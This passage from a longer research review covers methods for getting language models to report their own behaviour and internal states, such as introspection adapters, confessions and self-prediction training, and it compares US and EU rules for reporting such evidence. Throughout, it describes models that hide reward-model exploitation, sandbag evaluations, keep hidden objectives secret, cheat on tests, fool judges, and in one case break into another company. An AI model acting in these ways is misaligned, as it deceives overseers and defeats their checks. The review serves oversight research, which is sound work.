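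A harder case is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 fictional biases in a reward model (the model that scores answers during training) and to hide this. Asked 100 general questions with the adapter attached, it admitted 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never said that all of them were meant to please the reward model, so an overseer reading its answers would see a list of odd behaviours with no sign that they were related.

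This may be partly because the adapter had learned to describe one behaviour per model. Something similar happened with nine models that an attacker could have made through a developer's fine-tuning service. These models behaved normally unless they received a harmful request in code, which they answered in the same code. An automated summariser used the adapter's reports to identify the willingness to answer harmful requests in seven of the nine models at least once, but the reports never mentioned the code.

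### Invented reports and borrowed wording

The adapters also produce many false positives. They tend to make a model report some of the behaviours used in training even when it has none of them.

Shenoy and colleagues met this problem with two models that AISI had trained to sandbag, which means doing worse on a test on purpose. With the adapter, 33.0% of the responses claimed some kind of sandbagging. So did 15.8% of the responses from misbehaving models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single claim would raise an overseer's estimate for that model from 10% to

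(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19%

That is useful as a reason to investigate, especially since ten other detection methods had failed on these models. But the details in the reports were wrong. A typical report read "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". The subject and the password came from the adapter's training examples, not from the models under test. The adapter may have detected something like sandbagging and described it using the only vocabulary it had learned for such reports.

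The choice of training examples also affects how often a model reports correctly. On one group of AuditBench models, the average rate of correct reports was 40.5% when training left out copies with harmless roles and 25.6% when it included them. Two developers who use the same labels could therefore get different rates of correct reports from identical models if they train on different examples.

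Even correct reports lose detail. The judge in these tests accepted reports that named the right kind of behaviour without its specifics. Under its instructions, "I have issues with response length" matches a model that writes far too much, although the report doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. Overseers could recover some of this detail with a checklist, but only for behaviours that someone thought to list. When Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the training, an adapter could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a model had a named behaviour.

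### Reporting what a model was like before training

An introspection adapter is trained on copies of one base model and works on other variants of it. It mostly learns to report how a variant differs from the base. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an adapter could also report behaviour already present in the base by training new adapters on two models that had a hidden behaviour from the start. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and the other cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results.

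The two models reported the behaviour 22% and 26% of the time when they acquired it after adapter training, and 8% and 10% of the time when it was present throughout. Without an adapter, both reported it 0% of the time, so the method had some effect even in the second case.

This is a bigger problem for comparing model families than for auditing one. Someone checking a customised Llama wants to know what the customisation changed, but comparing Llama with Qwen means finding how the base models differ, and the adapters report those behaviours least often. The first-person labels don't help either, because two models trained on the same sentences will use the same words, so matching wording is no longer evidence that their internal states are similar.

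### Have researchers trained the same labels into several families?

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) seem to have made the closest published attempt to train a model to report in one format, in *Split Personality Training*. They train an adapter that stays off while the model answers, then turns on to write a review of the answer and a one-word verdict, PASS or FAIL.

To create training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. The model under study answered, and Claude then wrote the review, knowing which instructions had produced which answer. Someone reading only the answer would not know this. The full set has 28,321 examples on 11 topics, from six models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

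Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a version of the reward-exploiting Llama model. The best adapter flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the same responses flagged 46.1%, and the altered model reviewing itself without the adapter flagged none. The reviews often named the fictional biases, which an outside reader could not have known about. But the ordinary Llama had not been trained as a reviewer, so the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% reflects both training and access to the altered model's internals.

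The one-word verdicts left out information that was in the reviews. In many cases, the model described the bias it had exploited, argued that this was legitimate, and wrote PASS. An overseer who collected only the verdicts would have recorded these cases as clean.

The adapters for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B performed similarly on topics they had not been trained on, although they were poor at reporting made-up statistics. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that FAIL means the same thing in both models, because each reviewed its own answers and the common standard came from Claude's labels. A PASS from Qwen3 32B would also deserve more trust than one from Gemma 3 27B, because its verdicts were harder to manipulate. When an automated attacker tried to get a PASS for harmful answers, one extra sentence in the review instruction protected Qwen3 32B for 50 attempts. None of the instructions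 tested protected Gemma 3 27B, which gave a harmful answer a PASS after about four attempts on average.

Implanted behaviours would allow a better comparison than concept injection or activation maps, because researchers can put the same behaviour into Llama and Qwen and confirm by testing that both show it equally often. They could then train one adapter per model family on the same labels and compare the adapters' mistakes. If Llama's adapter confused flattery with excessive caution and Qwen's didn't, the word "flatters" would mean different things in the two sets of reports, even if both adapters had the same overall accuracy. This method would cover lasting habits, but probably not passing states such as uncertainty.

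### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more structured report. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write one on request after its answer. The report contains:

- every explicit or implicit instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met;
- an analysis of whether the answer met each one;
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

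A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. Its score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for the admission. In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and its confession marked the word-count objective as not met.

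Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. Overseers comparing two developers would need the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed, which also depends on how often each model misbehaves. With the same 4.4% figure, a model that misbehaves in 20% of cases fails to confess 22% of its misbehaviour, while one that misbehaves in 60% fails to confess about 7%.

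OpenAI can use the method on ordinary training tasks because the reward model doesn't need to be given the truth in advance. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect honest confessions anyway. If a lie in the confession would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can point to what it did wrong. In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure.

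The argument is weaker for subtle misconduct. If the judge would accept a lie 95% of the time but understand a complicated admission only 80% of the time, the model would get more reward by lying. The word-count cheat was easy to explain and check, so the experiment doesn't test this case.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The training made the model more likely to record bad behaviour as a failed objective instead of saying that it was unsure. Results on the sandbagging test, in which the model read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. The reward-exploiting Llama also reported its conduct without its motive.

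An overseer who counts failed objectives can also miss an admission, because a model may mention bad behaviour under "uncertainties" without marking any objective as failed. Barak and colleagues add that the rigid structure may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. They found that a monitor often did worse when reading confessions than when reading visible reasoning, although many of those tests looked at whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which confessions aren't designed to report.

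### Training models to explain their answers

A model doesn't need special access to its internal states to confess that it missed a required word count, since anyone could count the words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether models have such access by training them to explain themselves and each other.

In one task, the researchers add a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question. The explainer must predict whether removing the hint would change the target model's answer, and to what. In another, they run the model on "Paris is the capital of", replace part of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and ask what it will now answer. These are the percentages of exactly correct explanations when Qwen3 8B is the target:

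| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training accounts for most of the improvement, but a trained Qwen also explains Qwen better than a trained Llama does. In a third task, the explainer model describes what a direction in the target model's activations represents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and Qwen3 8B scored 70.3 on those same features.

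Part of the advantage in that task arises because an explainer of a different width has to learn a map from the target's activations to its own. Llama 3.1 70B scored 12.6 on whole activations from Llama 3.1 8B when its map started from random numbers, and 33.8 when the map was fitted beforehand. The 8B model scored 49.7 on its own activations. The hint task avoids this difficulty because its input is all text. A model could do well on it by working out what it would answer with and without the hint. That is still useful to an overseer, but the model would be repeating a computation rather than observing one.

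### Training models to predict their own behaviour

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (August 2026), Zeng, Assis and Wang cover a wider range of questions about a model's own behaviour. They note that earlier studies trained models to describe how they decide in narrow choice and classification tasks, but didn't show that the skill carried over to other kinds of question. Their benchmark has nine types of question, including whether an edit to the prompt would change the answer and how often a given feature would appear in the answer. When they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code was to call at least one function from a list of common ones, it said 92%, but only one of five code samples called any of them.

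High scores on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore report

skill = model's score − score of the best fixed guess

so that this model would have a skill of 0.

Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B were trained with the same question types and rewards. A reply earned up to 1 point for accuracy and another 0.5 for following the required format. Average skill improved in all three models, and some of the improvement carried over to question types not used in training.

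A model could earn much of the training reward without any self-knowledge, by learning the format and the most common answer. In Llama's training data for the yes-or-no question about edits, 57.5% of the examples had the same answer. A model that always gave that answer in the correct format would earn 0.5 + 0.575 = 1.075 points on average, or 72% of the maximum of 1.5. The training reward includes this credit, although the skill score used to evaluate the model removes it.

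Zeng and colleagues also had the trained models predict each other's behaviour. A model did not consistently predict its own behaviour better than other models did. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, though Qwen and GPT-OSS each had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour in one task.

These results make the evidence for privileged access less clear. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* finds that models generally explain themselves best, but if Qwen beats Llama at explaining Qwen, it could be because Qwen is better at explaining any model. Ruling this out requires comparisons in which each model explains both itself and the other, as in the paper's wider set of experiments. The two studies also cover different questions, and privileged access may help with some but not others. For now, overseers shouldn't assume that a model trained to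 report on itself is more accurate than another capable model with the same training.

### When report training changes the behaviour

Training can also make a model more likely to report information it already has. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer to a factual question. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

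The researchers then gave the model a hidden objective in its instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights whatever the cost, and told it to keep the objective secret. The untrained model denied having a hidden objective every time. The trained model admitted it almost every time and rarely invented one, for an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed admissions and no false ones. It revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. Training made the model more candid about an objective stated in its instructions, which it could report without access to its hidden states.

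The format of the questions still mattered after training. The model revealed most when Li and colleagues began with a multiple-choice question and then moved to open ones. It revealed less when asked whether it had caused harm than when asked about hidden objectives. A common form that asked only about "harm" would have missed some cases, partly because an overpriced flight isn't obviously harmful.

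Chaurasia, Tan and Li found in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that this training also teaches the model to give wrong answers. They tested a close variant of the method on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The trained model got 48% of them wrong, compared with at most 9% for the original model. With the unmodified method from *Spilling the Beans*, the error rate was 43%.

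When Chaurasia and colleagues trained the model on its own mistakes instead of errors supplied from outside, the error rate was only 11%, but the honesty no longer transferred well. To test this, they presented wrong and right answers as the model's own, told it to defend them and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether each answer was true. The version trained on supplied errors admitted to a mistake 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than for the untrained model. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

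Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning on models' own records also shifted the behaviour it was meant to describe. An adapter that stays off during normal use avoids this shift because the deployed model doesn't change, but the report then comes from a slightly different model. In the most accurate version of *Split Personality Training*, the adapter is on while the model rereads the answer, so the report is based on altered activations. Keeping the original activations lowered overall accuracy from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

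### Telling access from wording

A trained report can look right because the model has access to its own state, because it has learned what such reports usually contain, or because training has changed the model to fit them. Researchers can separate these possibilities with a few controls:

- **Train an outsider.** Give another model the same training examples and the same transcripts. If it reports just as accurately, the first model's accuracy isn't evidence of access. Barak and colleagues have proposed a related test, which is to check whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's.
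- **Shuffle the labels.** Train a second introspection adapter after assigning each description to the wrong copy. It would learn the wording and the format but no link between a copy and its behaviour. Its score would show how much a lenient judge gives for plausible wording.
- **Include clean models.** Run the trained reporter on models that have none of the listed behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless variant of Llama 70B to use as a control in their sandbagging test, so they couldn't rule out that the adapter was responding to some other shared feature.
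- **Change the state and keep the text.** After training, alter the model's activations or implant a new behaviour, then ask the same question about the same transcript. A grounded report should change. The new state should be one that never appeared in the training examples, or the model might only be choosing among sentences it has memorised.
- **Measure the behaviour again.** Test the model before and after report training with the same tasks, and compare its reports with both sets of results. Zeng and colleagues took most of their correct answers from the model as it was before training. When they recalculated those answers during training, they found no significant difference in performance.

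A model could pass all of these tests on implanted habits and still be unable to report that it is uncertain or that it suspects it is being tested. Controls for those states would need the same kind of independent evidence as the anchors for an activation map.

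## What do today's reporting rules ask about a model's internal states?

Developers can already collect evidence about their models' internal states from probes, verbalizers and trained reports such as confessions, but the main reporting rules in the United States and Europe don't specifically require them to file any of it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models, and the EU has a code of practice. All four deal mainly with what a model can do, what it has done and how its developer manages the risk, although the EU code leaves some room for internal evidence.

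### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

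Before releasing a model, a developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means the risk that the model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The laws don't specify what kind of evidence an assessment should use, so a developer could read the model's activations or rely entirely on behavioural tests.

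Incident reports are even shorter. The forms in California, New York and Illinois each have four entries: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers have 15 days to file in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

One kind of reportable incident comes close to being about internal states. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. None of the three laws defines "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control". Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury.

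Whether a technique is deceptive can depend on why the model used it. Suppose a coding agent deletes a log that its developer's monitor needs. Most people would call this an accident if the agent was clearing disk space, but deception if it was hiding something it had done earlier. Two developers could have identical incidents, and one might file a report while the other didn't.

California requires a yearly review only of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". From January 2027, the state must publish an annual report with aggregated information about incidents. Unless officials apply one meaning of "deceptive" when they review the filings, any totals will count incidents by each developer's own reading of the word. New York and Illinois could fix this sooner in their own laws, because their annual reports, due from 2028 and 2029, can recommend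 amendments.

Developers may never report some incidents that overseers would want to compare. For example, an OpenAI model broke into another company, Hugging Face. A break-in like that seems to fall outside the states' definitions of a reportable incident unless it injures someone, causes catastrophic damage or involves deceiving the model's own developer.

### How a developer's own promises could help

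The state laws can indirectly require evidence about internal states. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a developer committed in its framework to checking activations for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and then skipped the check, the developer could be fined up to $1 million in California, or up to $1 million for a first violation in New York.

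Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has met the law's requirements, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this, but doesn't have to examine the model itself. If a developer had promised to check a model's activations, the auditor could therefore ask for the records, but couldn't fault a developer that had never made that promise.

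Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This will make the summaries easier to collect, but two entries in the same format can still measure different things.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Enforcement of the underlying obligations was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

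The code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which helps all providers of general-purpose models record the information the Act requires. The Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its reporting duties are the most relevant to internal states.

Under that chapter, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, although the office can allow a short delay. The report describes the model's capabilities and propensities (its behavioural tendencies) and includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, but it doesn't have to supply activations.

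The report must also cover changes that could affect risk management. One example in the code is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans, because this could make safeguards less effective. The drop in how often GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning seems like the same sort of change.

Unlike the state laws, the code defines deception. It covers behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others" and doesn't require intent. Read literally, the definition would include a model that always gave the wrong date for a treaty, though this is presumably unintended. But the definition also gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. A low score can't establish that, since the model may have found the questions hard. A developer would also need evidence that the model had detected the evaluation, and the definition doesn't specify what evidence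 would be enough.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess loss of control, along with three other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The code also requires more detailed incident reports than the state laws do. A final report must include a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. A developer could add that the model believed its target was simulated, but the code doesn't specifically require this. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so it is more likely than the state laws to cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

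The code refers to activations most directly when it discusses outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices, which list activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought as examples of what adequate access might include. Gradients show how small internal changes would affect the output, and logits are the model's scores for each possible next token. The Model Report must describe what access evaluators had and include any available reports from them, so the AI Office could learn whether anyone outside the company had read the activations. If evaluators could also alter activations, they could run the grounding tests that Shiller says can currently be run only inside the companies.

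| Rule | Evidence about internal states | Deception | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not requested | "Deceptive techniques", undefined | Undefined |
| New York RAISE Act | Not requested | Same wording, undefined | Undefined |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not requested, though auditors could check a developer's promises | Same wording, undefined | Undefined |
| EU code | Legibility of reasoning and evaluators' access to activations, both as examples | Defined by behaviour | A risk that developers must always assess |

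None of these rules has a separate entry for white-box evidence, meaning evidence from a model's activations or other internals. No proposed standard for evaluation or incident reports seems to have one yet either. Developers can include such evidence in the general entries, but they decide how to describe it.

### Different measures of test awareness

All three state laws let a developer include its transparency report in a system card, the document that companies publish about a new model and its safety tests. The developer chooses the terms and the measures. Suppose three system cards each state that a model was "aware of being tested" in 20% of test runs:

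| Card | Evidence | A run counts if |
|---|---|---|
| A | Visible reasoning | the model writes that it may be in a test |
| B | Verbalizer | the description of at least one of 50 sampled tokens mentions a test |
| C | Follow-up question | the model answers "yes" when asked whether this was a test |

Card A's figure misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down, so it could fall just because a newer model writes less. The question behind card C may make the model suspicious. Its answers may also reflect how willing the model is to say "yes", a problem that also affects concept-injection tests.

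Card B uses the rule that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied to Claude, and its figure depends heavily on the number of tokens. Suppose the model never suspects a test, but the verbalizer mentions one by mistake at 0.45% of tokens. If these mistakes are independent, the share of runs that count is

1 − (1 − 0.0045)⁵⁰ ≈ 20%

Sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise it to about 36%, with no change in the model.

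The EU code would help here because a Model Report must explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation. But developers send the full report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, so an outside researcher comparing the three cards might see only "20%" and not how each developer arrived at it.

### Chalmers's thought log

A common vocabulary would need to specify what the model is supposed to be aware of, and in what sense. Researchers could do this by describing AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes, as the philosopher David Chalmers proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025). A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "this is a test". An attitude is how the system relates to that claim. For example, the system might believe the claim, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of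 argument.

Chalmers argues that finding the concepts in a model isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

He proposes a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes that a second system would compile from the first one's computations. A complete list could be infinite, since anyone who believes one claim arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. The log could instead list only the attitudes active at the time, or only the most important ones.

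Anthropic's rigged calculator shows why such a log would be useful. Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned 492. A log of that moment might read as follows, with invented numbers for the model's degree of confidence:

- Judgement (0.98): the sum is 491.
- Judgement (0.90): the tool returned a wrong figure.
- Goal: the user gets the correct sum.

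If the last line instead read "Goal: the user does not learn that the tool failed", the model could write exactly the same answer, but only this second log would record an attempt to deceive. Legislators could define "deceptive techniques" as acts that a model carries out with the goal of giving its developer a false belief.

Chalmers draws on a 1974 paper by the philosopher David Lewis for the format of an entry. Each entry records who has the attitude, whether it is a belief or a desire, how strong it is, when it occurs, and a sentence that expresses its content in a given context. It also records whether the sentence is in the subject's language or the interpreter's. This matters for idiolects because an overseer could require every entry to use the overseer's own terms. Recording strength would also help an overseer, because "suspects a test" could mean a confidence of 0.3 in one model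 and 0.9 in another.

Chalmers also suggests "mechanism logging", which would record the internal mechanisms behind each attitude. The laws and the EU code lack this kind of entry.

### Difficulties with the log

No current method can produce such a log reliably. Chalmers reviews the main candidates as they stood in January 2025:

- Causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact by disrupting its activations and restoring them piece by piece. It handles one fact at a time, and the results are fragile. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower.
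- Probes need examples where researchers already know the truth, and they work better for beliefs than for goals. One method combines a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which belong together, so it can read out that Greg lives in Italy. But it can find only the kinds of claim that its designers chose.
- Sparse autoencoders can turn up concepts that nobody looked for, but they mostly find concepts instead of whole propositions.
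- Chains of thought already consist of sentences, but they can be false and leave out important attitudes.

Verbalizers, most of which came later, partly combine these strengths because they write open-ended sentences that can mention goals and suspicions. But individual claims in those sentences are often false, so a log made from them would look right but contain many wrong entries.

A deeper problem is also deciding what would make an entry correct. Chalmers describes two common principles. Under the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, which is roughly what a probe tests. Under the second, it represents whatever it leads the system to act on, which is closer to what steering tests. He reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone, and that the second often leaves several interpretations open. A failing score on a dangerous-capabilities test,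 for example, fits both a model that knows the answers and wants to fail and one that wants to pass but doesn't know them. More evidence about what the model knows would help, but it would not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection that a reaction to artificial-looking prompts can resemble a belief about being tested.

The content of a model's internal states may also depend on its surroundings. On a popular view in philosophy, what a person refers to by "water" depends partly on which liquid is in their environment. If the same is true of AI systems, two models with matching activations could still have beliefs about different things. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the system's computations, or describing content more neutrally, for instance as "the clear liquid around here". A deployed agent's entry could refer to "the server I am connected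 to", and an overseer could separately check whether that server was real.

Some critics doubt that AI systems have beliefs. Chalmers thinks researchers can avoid this dispute by using looser notions of goal and representation that apply even to a thermostat. This seems enough for overseers, who need to predict what a model will do and don't have to decide whether it has a mind. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland raise a harder objection, that belief and desire are crude categories even for people. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need to replace these categories with more precise ones. A regulator who fixed the categories too early could produce a form that every developer completes in the same way but that fits none of their models well.

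A model's answers may also change so much with the prompt that it has no settled belief to record. Chalmers compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people, and suggests that such models may have beliefs only relative to a context. Each log entry would then have to include the prompt, and an overseer could compare two models only where their contexts matched. Chalmers also warns that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade the log, so a log with no worrying entries wouldn't prove that a model is safe.
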